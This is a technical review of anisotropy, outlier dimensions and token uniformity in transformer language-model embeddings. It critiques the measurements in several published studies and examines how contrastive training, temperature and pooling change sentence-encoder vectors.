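Ethayarajh ran sentences from STS benchmarks through BERT-base, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent network with two hidden layers. Words drawn at random from different sentences had an average cosine similarity well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores the context. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and climbed to almost 1 in layer 12. Anisotropy also tended to rise with depth in BERT, but fell sharply in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to giving words context-dependent vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

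The same study measured how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another using self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts minus the average cosine between random words. Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values, although they don't have several distinct meanings, so the variety of contexts a word appears in seems to affect its vectors more than ambiguity does.

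The subtraction exaggerates this trend. A cosine cannot exceed 1, and Timkey and van Schijndel's baseline for GPT-2's last layer is 0.885, so the corrected self-similarity there could be at most 0.115, even if the model gave a word the same vector in every sentence. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that self-similarity in BERT and RoBERTa rose when they set the outlier coordinates to zero. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context is therefore a side effect of the narrow cone.

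### Whether the tokens of one text converge

Two measurements of BERT seem to disagree about whether tokens become more uniform with depth. Yan and colleagues compared the tokens within each input at layers 0, 7 and 12 on a dataset of paraphrases. The median singular value fell by two thirds, while the skewness of the singular values and the similarity between tokens rose, which suggests increasing uniformity. But Ethayarajh's corrected IntraSim, which compares the words of one sentence with their average, fell with depth, except in layer 12.

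Much of the conflict arises because Yan and colleagues did not subtract a baseline, so their token similarity rises whenever all tokens, from any text, move closer together. Their singular values have the same problem. A coordinate with a large and nearly constant value in every token adds one very large singular value to each text's matrix, which lowers the median on a normalized scale even if the tokens differ as much as before in every other coordinate. Their last-layer results are also hard to interpret, because they describe that layer as shaped by the task's labels, which suggests that they measured fine-tuned models.

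Ethayarajh's falling curve does not clearly show that tokens become less similar either. IntraSim and its baseline are mismatched, so a 20-token sentence whose tokens are no more alike than random ones has a corrected score of 0.29 when the baseline is 0.25, but only 0.05 when the baseline is 0.9. A growing baseline therefore lowers the score by itself, and BERT's baseline generally grows with depth.

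Shi and colleagues measured a token similarity above 0.9 in the last layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but without a baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel measured 0.745 for random tokens in the pretrained version of that layer. If fine-tuning left this baseline roughly unchanged, most of the 0.9 is anisotropy and perhaps 0.15 to 0.2 is token uniformity. Pretrained models thus show strong anisotropy and more modest token uniformity, and how the latter changes with depth remains uncertain.

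### A few coordinates produce most of the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel applied their breakdown of the cosine by coordinate to tokens from English Wikipedia. For comparison, they included word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. In the last column of the table, a value near 1 means that deleting the top coordinate barely changes which pairs look similar.

| Model | Mean cosine | Share of top coordinate | Share of top three | Squared correlation after deleting the top one |
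|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate out of 768 contributes 0.447 of the mean cosine of 0.506, and the other 767 together contribute 0.059. Deleting that coordinate almost completely changes which pairs of tokens look similar. In GPT-2, deleting one coordinate mostly preserves the ranking of pairs, but deleting the top three lowers the squared correlation to 0.232. The published figures for deleting three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, which suggests a copying error in one of the two columns, though this doesn't affect the conclusion.

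An outlier coordinate must be about 28 times the typical size of the other 767 to make up half of a vector's squared length, assuming the others vary randomly around zero. If it has that same value in every token, two random tokens have a cosine of about 0.5. XLNet's outlier in layer 12 has a mean of 180, more than 200 times the typical size. If every token had exactly that value, the mean cosine would be about 0.99. But layer 12 is not among XLNet's two most anisotropic layers, which have mean cosines of 0.887 and 0.981, so the value must vary widely between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel likewise observe that the outliers in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet have exceptionally high variance.

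In all four transformers, the outlier values respond strongly to full stops, to the first position in the input, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the first position have an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. In RoBERTa, the average for tokens elsewhere is 0.564. The cosine similarity between two token vectors from these models therefore partly reflects punctuation and position.

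### How outliers grow during pretraining

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in the model's weights rather than in its vectors. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalization. After rescaling a token's vector, this step multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\hat{x}_i + \beta_i$$

Because all tokens share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, a large bias $\beta_i$ pushes every vector in the same direction, which makes the vectors anisotropic. A large $\gamma_i$ magnifies the differences between tokens in that coordinate. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier if both $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ lay at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers, with looser limits for two of the six models. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

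They then trained a smaller BERT, with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, and recorded its normalization weights every 2,000 steps. Some weights began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the training loss began to fall. By the end, one coordinate was an outlier by their definition, whereas the published model of the same size has two.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, point out that the learning rate also finished its initial increase at 50,000 steps, so the timing could be a coincidence. They used published checkpoints to follow a full-sized BERT through 2 million training steps. Its outliers were coordinates 218 and 674 at every checkpoint. They fine-tuned the model from each checkpoint on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then switched off the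 outliers. From step 80,000 onwards, removing coordinate 218 clearly lowered accuracy. The drop grew steadily until about step 1,000,000 and then varied from checkpoint to checkpoint. Coordinate 674 became important only later in training. The model therefore comes to depend on its outliers gradually, while it is also getting better at language.

### What causes the outliers

The three main explanations concern layer normalization, positional embeddings and token frequency.

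Layer normalization explains how outliers persist, because its weights apply to every token in a layer and residual connections carry the result to later layers. It does not explain why training enlarges particular weights, which Kovaleva and colleagues leave as an open question. Outliers also occur in GPT-2, which uses Pre-Norm rather than BERT's Post-Norm. GPT-2's outliers appear in the weights of the MLP that produces each layer's output.

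Luo and colleagues trace outliers to positional embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT adds to tokens to encode word order. In the BERT model they examined, one coordinate is the minimum in 96.6% of token vectors. The same coordinate is the minimum in the positional embedding of the first position, but the embeddings of other positions have no such outlier. In RoBERTa, one coordinate is the maximum in every token vector they examined and in 99.8% of positional embeddings from the fourth position onwards. Classifiers they trained to predict a token's position from its vector also relied heavily on these coordinates.

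To test whether positional embeddings cause the outliers, they trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with positional embeddings and one without. Outliers appeared only in the model with positional embeddings, but the other model hardly learned the task. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it was choosing between, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with positional embeddings. Outliers seem to emerge as a model learns to predict words, so the second model might have lacked them for reasons other than its missing positional embeddings. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed weights in the input embeddings of a trained BERT, including the positional ones, and abnormally large values still appeared in later layers. This shows that later layers can produce outliers without one at the input, though positions could still play a role during training.

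Puccetti and colleagues attribute outliers to token frequency. In BERT-base, the size of a token's value in coordinates 308 and 381 correlates much more strongly with how often the token occurs in the pretraining data than it does in random coordinates. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for 381. Leaving out BERT's special tokens did not change the overall trend.

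They also trained three versions of a smaller BERT on text with different token frequencies. RoBERTa-style training puts a separator token after every sentence, which makes the separator very common.

| Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI | After removing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
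| Separator after every sentence, with many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency explanation, because flattening the token distribution nearly removed the model's dependence on outliers. The replacement also damaged the text, and the model was worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could partly account for the reduced dependence. The second row fits the explanation less well, because making the separator about ten times rarer removed one of the model's two outliers but made the model depend much more heavily on the other. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more.

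Models trained on other types of data give mixed support for skewed token frequencies as the cause of outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or a speech model, which they attribute to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 symbols. They did find two in a Vision Transformer, which processes image patches, and removing both lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.5% to 84.9%. Images have no token frequencies in the usual sense, so a skewed vocabulary can't be the only cause.

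The evidence for frequency is still better than the evidence for positional embeddings, since the retrained models in the frequency experiment could at least perform the task. The two explanations also overlap, because BERT's classification token comes first in every input, and the full stop is very common and usually comes at the end of a sentence. That may be why Timkey and van Schijndel found outlier dimensions that respond to position and punctuation in the same models.

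Puccetti and colleagues link these coordinates to attention in BERT. Many tokens attend to the same few targets, mostly separators and punctuation, which produces vertical stripes in the attention maps. Zeroing the outliers removes the stripes. Across 1,500 sequences, tokens with large outlier values also tended to receive more attention from all other tokens. The outliers may therefore mark tokens on which a head can place its attention when it has little to add, much like the attention sinks that Súkeník and colleagues found in decoders.

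### Deletion experiments that seem to disagree

Researchers who deleted outliers have variously reported severe damage, clear improvement and no effect. The table lists some of these results. Newer models have long surpassed the ones tested, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. SST-2 is a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, and STS-B is one of the STS benchmarks.

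| Study | Change to the vectors | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Outliers zeroed in every layer of RoBERTa | Loss on masked words (lower is better) | 1.99 | 7.85 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Outliers zeroed in every layer of BERT, after fine-tuning | STS-B | 88.8 | 44.7 |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Outliers zeroed in every layer of BERT, before fine-tuning | STS-B | 88.8 | 87.2 |
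| Luo and colleagues | Outliers zeroed in BERT's output, with no fine-tuning | STS-B | 58.61 | 63.06 |
| Luo and colleagues | Outliers zeroed in BERT's output, new classifier | SST-2 accuracy | 85.9% | 85.4% |

Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed two outlier coordinates in every layer of RoBERTa. This changed only 48 weights but raised the loss from 2.00, equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, to the equivalent of choosing among about 2,600. Zeroing two random coordinates left the loss at 2.00. In a fine-tuned BERT, zeroing both outliers lowered the score by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task.

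This damage more likely occurs because later layers have adapted to the outliers than because the outliers store irreplaceable knowledge. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them before fine-tuning, the model relearned the tasks and lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points. The vanishing stripes suggest that attention heads use the outliers to find separators. Layer normalization also divides each vector by its spread, which a large outlier inflates. If a coordinate makes up half of a vector's squared length, removing it makes the next normalization enlarge all the other coordinates by about 40%.

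Luo and colleagues left the network unchanged and deleted coordinates only from its finished vectors, so the deletion could affect only the comparison between vectors. A coordinate related to position had accounted for most of the cosine similarity. Removing it raised the STS-B score by 4.45 points, and RoBERTa's score rose by 4.01. A classifier trained on the same vectors did not improve, because it can learn a small weight for an unhelpful coordinate, while cosine similarity has no learned weights. Luo and colleagues report the best layer for each score, so the gain at any fixed layer could be smaller or larger.

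Timkey and van Schijndel obtained a similar improvement for single words. They compared cosines with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Standardizing the vectors, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked best. It raised the correlation with the ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, as expected if the outliers there also vary widely between tokens. After standardization, the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better, which shows that they still contained information about word meaning that the outliers had obscured in the cosines.

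They also tested whether the outliers affect the model's predictions by zeroing one coordinate at a time in one of the last four layers and measuring how the predicted words changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine made almost no difference. Kovaleva and colleagues raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by removing two coordinates, but they removed them in all layers. When they switched off BERT's outliers in the last layer only, the model also worked almost normally. A model can therefore depend on an outlier in its earlier layers even if removing it from the last layer barely changes the output.

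Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, ran the opposite experiment, keeping one outlier and discarding every other dimension. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. In each model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and predicted the label from whether its value was above or below a threshold. Average accuracy over the five tasks fell only from 81.90% to 79.66% in GPT-2, but from 83.58% to 69.43% in BERT and from 88.17% to 71.21% in RoBERTa.

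The result for GPT-2 shows that an outlier dimension can hold nearly all the information a fine-tuned model needs for a yes-or-no decision, so deleting outliers without checking could destroy useful information. It doesn't show that the outlier held this information before fine-tuning. Training for two answers encourages separation of the texts along a single direction, and a coordinate that already varies strongly is well suited to this. Even in BERT, accuracy on one task fell by only 0.56% when Rudman and colleagues used the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance instead of the highest.

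The findings are compatible because the experiments removed outlier dimensions at different points and then used the vectors for different purposes. Correcting the outliers in the output usually helps when comparing pretrained vectors by cosine. Removing them from every layer of a working model harms it, and removing them from a fine-tuned model's output can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the fine-tuning encoded in those dimensions.

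### Anisotropy without outliers

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, argue that outliers always increase anisotropy but that anisotropy can occur without them. An outlier shifts every vector in the same direction, but a shift of the same size spread over many coordinates narrows the cone just as much, and no single coordinate stands out.

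The first half of this claim depends on the definition of an outlier. Rudman and colleagues count any coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average, and such a coordinate can vary around zero without raising the mean cosine. Hämmerl and colleagues define outliers by the coordinate's mean, so their outliers must raise the mean cosine, but sometimes only a little. Suppose the coordinates' means are scattered around zero and the outlier's mean is only three standard deviations away. In a model with 768 dimensions, the outlier then contributes about 1% of the squared length of the average vector.

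Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is anisotropic without having a dominant coordinate. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) measured its last layer on Wikipedia text in six languages and found no major outliers. The mean cosine between random tokens was between 0.24 and 0.27 in every language, and no coordinate contributed more than 4.1% of it. In English BERT, the mean cosine was 0.34, and a single coordinate contributed 38.5% of it.

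In Rajaee and Pilehvar's measurements of English BERT, 0.21 of the mean cosine remains without this coordinate's share, which is close to mBERT's level. This contradicts their conclusion that the coordinate dominates the model's anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel found strong dominance in BERT's layers 10 and 11, but this may not hold for its output. In the last layer, an outlier seems to add to a more general tendency that BERT and mBERT share. Word frequency may be part of that tendency, since Rajaee and Pilehvar found that words of similar frequency lie close together in mBERT even though it lacks a dominant coordinate.

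Hämmerl and colleagues did find outliers in mBERT, and attribute the disagreement to two differences in method. They used the version of the model that distinguishes capital letters, and they averaged each sentence's tokens into one vector before measuring. They also looked at more than one layer. The details largely resolve the conflict:

| Model and layer | Mean cosine between sentences | Contribution of the outliers |
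|---|---|---|
| mBERT, layer 8 | 0.73 | 0.57, from three coordinates |
| mBERT, last layer | 0.61 | about 0.10, from seven coordinates |
| XLM-R, last layer | 0.99 | 0.98, from two coordinates |

Rajaee and Pilehvar studied only mBERT's last layer, where the outliers that Hämmerl and colleagues identified account for about a sixth of the anisotropy and the largest contributes only 0.03. In both studies, then, no coordinate dominates mBERT's output. In layer 8, however, a single coordinate contributes 0.39. Kovaleva and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on such coordinates by zeroing mBERT's outliers in every layer, which raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92, a larger increase than in English BERT. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, two coordinates produce nearly all of the cosine.

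Rajaee and Pilehvar also use mBERT to argue against Luo and colleagues' claim that positional embeddings cause outliers, since mBERT has positional embeddings but, they say, no outliers. However, mBERT does have outliers in its inner layers, which undermines this argument. Even if it had none, positional embeddings could still contribute to outliers in other models.

The two studies also report very different levels of anisotropy for mBERT's last layer, about 0.25 for tokens and 0.61 for sentences. Pooling alone could produce most of this gap. Suppose all token vectors have length 1, tokens from different sentences have an average cosine of $b$, and tokens within a sentence have an average cosine of $w$. The cosine between the averages of two $n$-token sentences is then about

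$$\frac{n\,b}{1 + (n-1)\,w}$$

With $n = 20$, $b = 0.25$ and $w = 0.4$, this is 0.58. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes individual tokens but keeps what they all share, so it narrows the cone. This is one reason a sentence encoder can give unrelated texts a high score even when their tokens are only moderately anisotropic.

Hämmerl and colleagues found that mBERT's anisotropy also varies with language. The mean cosine between sentences was 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili, and it tended to be higher for languages with less pretraining data. Sundanese was one exception, with a mean of 0.64 despite having even less data than Swahili.

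Overall scores cannot show whether a narrow cone lies along one coordinate or across many. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point for IsoScore\*, a later version of IsoScore designed for use during training. The score depends only on two sums over the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so it measures the amount of anisotropy but not which coordinates it lies along. Rotating all the vectors can spread a single outlier across all 768 coordinates without changing either IsoScore\* or the mean cosine. Breaking the cosine down by coordinate, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, is the simplest way to tell the cases apart.

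### Whether self-attention makes anisotropy inevitable

A common explanation of anisotropy in language models is that the training loss gradually moves the vectors of rare tokens in a similar direction. Most tokens in natural text are rare, and each time the model predicts some other token, the loss pushes their vectors away. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether this is the whole explanation by measuring models that should largely avoid the effect.

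They began with models that read characters or bytes instead of word pieces. All of them had clearly anisotropic vectors in at least one layer, and the models that both read and predicted only characters or bytes were more anisotropic than the others. They then measured models trained on speech and images. In the three speech models, the average cosine between random vectors was at least 0.2 in every layer. One of the three was wav2vec 2.0, in which Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers, so it is another example of anisotropy without them. Most of the convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, were close to isotropic, but ResNet-50 was not.

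Godey and colleagues also examined a single untrained transformer layer with BERT's initial weights. They fed it random token vectors, adding the same vector to each and gradually increasing that vector's length. The output was always slightly more anisotropic than the input, and attention concentrated more sharply on a few tokens as the shared vector grew. As a real BERT trained, the averages of its query and key vectors, from which attention computes its scores, drifted along the same line, and attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy is a consequence.

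The result for the untrained layer fits the averaging effect of attention, which shrinks the differences between tokens relative to what they share. The residual connection weakens this effect, which could be why the increase was small in a single layer.

This is only a tendency, because training can counteract it. Godey and colleagues themselves found exceptions. MiT, an image transformer with self-attention, had isotropic vectors, and the Vision Transformer had a low average cosine in every layer. For language models, Machina and Mercer (2024) report in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models, which are ordinary transformer decoders, have isotropic vectors. Rudman and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller Pythia models, which had far fewer outliers after fine-tuning than BERT or RoBERTa.

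Godey and colleagues are right that a skewed vocabulary is not the only cause of anisotropy, but calling it "inherent" is too strong. Architecture seems to make anisotropy likely, and data and training determine how much of it remains.

They also tested whether anisotropy follows from a shift of all vectors in one direction, by correlating the mean cosine with the length of the average vector across layers. For several models, including the speech model HuBERT, they found no significant correlation and took this as a sign that something other than a shift was involved. However, they used raw vectors, whose overall length can change from layer to layer and hide the relationship. For vectors of length 1, the length of the average vector determines the mean cosine exactly. The missing correlations therefore do not show that a cone can form without a shared shift.

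### Measurements of recent models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the input embedding tables of six recent language models. These tables hold each token's vector before any attention.

| Model | Mean cosine between tokens | Length of the average vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
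| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By mean cosine, five of the six tables are fairly close to isotropic. The exception is the smallest model, and Shravan suspects that limited training is the reason. GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama by this measure, but Shravan describes it as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, apart from SmolLM2. That figure compares the lengths of the average vectors, 21.99 and 0.35, and ignores the lengths of the individual vectors, which are much longer in GPT-OSS. If the vectors in a table have similar lengths, dividing the length of the average by the square root of the mean cosine gives an estimate of that length, roughly 100 for GPT-OSS and 1 for Llama.

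These tables provide little evidence about the deeper layers, because the input layer was also the least anisotropic part of the older models, and GPT-2 still reached a mean cosine of almost 1 at its output.

The closest counterparts to BERT's outliers in the inner layers of newer models are the "massive activations" described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). These values are up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same layer and occur in a few fixed coordinates, but only at a few tokens, such as the first token of the input or the first full stop. An outlier in BERT is large for nearly every token and therefore narrows the whole cone, whereas a massive activation distorts only the vectors of the tokens where it occurs. Massive activations would therefore have little effect on a mean cosine over random tokens, but they would affect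 mean pooling, because a single value thousands of times larger than the rest can dominate the average of an entire text.

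## What happens to the vectors during contrastive training

Contrastive training usually moves the vectors of different texts apart and the token vectors within each text closer together. It therefore tends to reduce anisotropy and increase token uniformity. The size of these effects depends on the temperature, the length of the texts and the pretrained model, and some popular encoders remain strongly anisotropic.

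### Two encoders before and after training

Xiao and colleagues studied two widely used sentence encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, both trained with a contrastive loss on more than a billion pairs of texts. They compared each encoder with the pretrained model it came from, MPNet or MiniLM, on 1,359 sentences from the STS-B benchmark, which neither encoder had seen in training.

The average cosine between random tokens fell almost to zero in the last layer of both encoders, and fell less in the middle layers. Similarity within a sentence rose steeply in the last layer, reaching 0.834 in the MPNet encoder after subtracting the random baseline.

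Subtracting the baseline exaggerates this rise. If the tokens of a sentence had a raw similarity of 0.83 before and after training, and the baseline fell from 0.5 to 0, the corrected score would still go from 0.33 to 0.83. Either way, after training, tokens of the same sentence are very similar and tokens of different sentences are not.

Training also removed the outlier dimension that dominated MPNet. The shares in the table refer to self-similarity (the same word in different sentences), and the last row to the cosines of random tokens.

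| Last layer | MPNet, pretrained | MPNet, contrastive | MiniLM, pretrained | MiniLM, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top coordinate | 54.8% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of top three | 74.1% | 1.4% | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Coordinates that make up half | 1 of 768 | 209 of 768 | 31 of 384 | 121 of 384 |
| Squared correlation after deleting top three | 0.210 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.836 |

If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, 384 of them would account for half of the similarity. The trained MPNet encoder is much closer to this even distribution but has not reached it. MiniLM had no comparable outlier before training. Its coordinates' shares of the similarity also became more even, but deleting the top three coordinates changed the ranking of pairs more after training than before.

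Average self-similarity changed little, but different kinds of words changed in opposite directions. Among the 400 most frequent tokens, the vectors for nouns such as "onion", "piano" and "guitar" became more consistent from sentence to sentence, while those for "has", "is" and "are" became less consistent. The correction for anisotropy cannot produce this pattern, because it shifts every word's score by the same amount. The changes in the two encoders had a correlation above 0.8 across all 400 tokens, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

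### Why the tokens of a text converge

Xiao and colleagues attribute the convergence to differences in how much words help the encoder tell whether two texts match. Content words help most, so their vectors become stable. Function words such as "has" help little, so their vectors follow those of the content words around them. Xiao and colleagues also argue that mean pooling encourages the convergence, because the average of a text's token vectors has to match the average of its partner's.

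To illustrate the argument about pooling, suppose a sentence has ten token vectors of length 1. The vectors for two content words point in the same topic direction, and those for eight function words are at right angles to it and to each other. A paraphrase has the same two content words and eight different function words, whose vectors are also at right angles to all the others. The cosine between the two sentences' average vectors is 4/12, or 0.33. If all the function-word vectors pointed in the topic direction, the cosine would be 1.

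This cosine could rise without convergence if the function words' vectors shrank until they hardly affected the average. Layer normalization largely rules this out in BERT and MPNet.

The changes in the vectors have been measured, but the explanation for them is conjecture, and the authors call much of it speculation. Their comparison of pooling methods is evidence that mean pooling is not the full explanation. Similarity between tokens in the same sentence also rose when they trained with CLS pooling, and it rose most with max pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate. With CLS pooling, the loss doesn't use the other tokens' final vectors, so they have no average to match. They probably converge because every token in a layer passes through the same weights.

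There is better evidence that content words gain influence. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each input word contributes to the sentence vector. Its main method, integrated gradients, starts from a sentence of blank padding tokens, gradually replaces them with the real words, and adds up each word's effect on the output. The paper compares these contributions with each word's information gain, which measures how far the vocabulary of sentences containing the word differs from that of the whole corpus. Information gain is close to zero for "the" and high for "NLP".

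In pretrained BERT with CLS pooling, information gain explained none of the variation in word contributions. After training with the unsupervised method of Gao and colleagues, it explained 32%. For MPNet with mean pooling, the share rose from 0.6% to 21.6%. In sentences about a man playing guitar or a child riding a horse, the nouns gained weight, and "is" and the full stop lost it.

BERT with mean pooling is an exception. Information gain already explained 24.4% of the variation before training, and it explained 22.9% in the trained model, Sentence-BERT. But training made the weighting about twice as steep, strengthening an existing pattern. Even in the best case, information gain leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

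Kurita and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the weighting. A text that matches a sentence containing a word $w$ is likely to use words that often occur alongside $w$, while a negative uses words from the corpus at large. Information gain measures the difference between these two distributions, so a word with a high gain helps tell positives from negatives. The proof uses dot products instead of cosines and ignores how attention mixes tokens, so it supports the weighting but cannot explain the convergence.

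### What mean pooling loses

Averaging token vectors discards how they spread around their mean, so two texts with quite different tokens could end up with the same vector. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this loss with a score they call SOCM:

$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma, \qquad d_\mu = \frac{1 - \cos(\mu_1, \mu_2)}{2}$$

$\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean vectors of two texts, and $d_\Sigma$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the spreads of their tokens differ. The score is highest when the means coincide and the spreads differ. The table gives averages over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts.

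| Pretrained model | SOCM | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | 0.193 (SimCSE, mean pooling), 0.029 (E5-base), 0.018 (GTE-base) |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | 0.313 (all-MiniLM-L12-v2), 0.099 (E5-small), 0.055 (GTE-small) |
| MPNet | 0.117 | 0.100 (all-mpnet-base-v2) |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | 0.122 (nomic-embed-text-v1.5) |

Seven of the eight encoders had a lower score than the model they started from. The exception, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, also scored higher than its starting model on a second dataset of web passages, as did the nomic encoder.

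The fall in the score from BERT to GTE-base is mostly due to token uniformity. The score fell by a factor of 22. Moving text vectors apart, from a cosine of 1 to a cosine of 0, can at most halve it, so the term for the tokens' spread must have fallen at least elevenfold. This measurement does not subtract a baseline, so it independently confirms that contrastive training can make the tokens of a text more alike.

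A low SOCM does not show that an encoder has preserved the information in a text. When all tokens of a text have nearly identical vectors, averaging them loses little, but the layers before pooling may already have discarded that information. An encoder that mapped every token of every text to the same vector would have a perfect score of 0.

Hara and colleagues also found that in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base, the output of the attention step is more concentrated than its input. The models differ in how much variation the residual connection adds back. In the last layer, the spread of the incoming tokens relative to the length of the average output vector is close to zero in GTE-base and larger in BERT. Attention thus seems to pull tokens together both before and after contrastive training, but less of their original variety survives after training. Hara and colleagues do not explain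 why training has this effect.

Across the twelve models, those with a lower SOCM tended to score better on MTEB, a broad benchmark for text encoders (rank correlation −0.678). Four of the twelve are pretrained models that were not trained to produce text vectors, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between models with and without that training.

### Temperature and text length

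To test how the temperature affects these changes, Xiao and colleagues trained MPNet on 314,000 pairs of sentences in which one entails the other. Each run lasted 4,912 steps with batches of 64. They compared temperatures of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 and measured the vectors every 200 steps. Higher temperatures gave lower anisotropy, shorter token vectors and greater similarity between tokens in the same sentence.

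The effect of temperature on anisotropy follows from the loss formula. If all 63 negatives have the same cosine with a text, a loss of 0.01 requires the positive's cosine to exceed theirs by 0.22 at a temperature of 0.025, by 0.44 at 0.05 and by 0.87 at 0.1. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, only the highest of these three temperatures forces the negatives to be nearly orthogonal to the text.

The authors suspect that tokens within a sentence can become too similar, which may explain why encoders trained at a temperature of 0.1 perform worse. They did not test this separately from the other effects of temperature. Batch size mattered much less. At a temperature of 0.05, batches of 16, 64 and 256 gave similar final values.

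Contrastive training usually reduces anisotropy, but at very low temperatures it can increase it. In a second set of runs, with temperatures from 0.001 to 1, the model trained at the lowest temperature was more anisotropic than the pretrained model. This helps explain why some contrastively trained encoders, such as multilingual-e5-base, still give unrelated texts high similarity scores.

The improvement may also be limited to texts like those in the training data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained MiniLM on pairs of duplicate questions averaging 13.9 tokens. They repeated each test sentence 100 times to make it longer without changing its meaning. The cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Over a larger set of sentences, both anisotropy and token uniformity increased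 with repetition, whereas both decreased in the pretrained MiniLM.

Their explanation is that repetition copies every token except CLS, so attention shifts from CLS to the words. If a token gave CLS 20% of its attention, a hundred copies would reduce this to about 0.25% and increase each word's total weight by about a quarter. Content words gain the most in absolute terms because they started with the most attention. But the ratio between content words and function words stays the same, so this can account for only part of the extra convergence. The experiment does not separate length from repetition, so an ordinary long document might behave differently.

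### The number of dimensions in use rises and then falls

In *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded BERT's rank and STS-B score every five steps during training with unsupervised SimCSE, the method of Gao and colleagues. They define rank as the number of singular values needed to cover most of their total, which differs from effective rank.

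The rank rose sharply, peaked, and then declined. In Phase 1, up to the peak, the vectors spread out rapidly over the sphere while alignment got worse. In Phase 2, from the peak to the best score on the STS-B development set, the spread stayed about the same and alignment partly recovered. Across the recorded steps, the correlation between rank and STS score was 0.85 in Phase 1 and −0.81 in Phase 2.

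Rank probably rises in Phase 1 more because the cone widens than because the vectors use new dimensions. Rank is defined without centring the vectors, so it rises as the cone widens, even if the differences between texts occupy the same directions as before.

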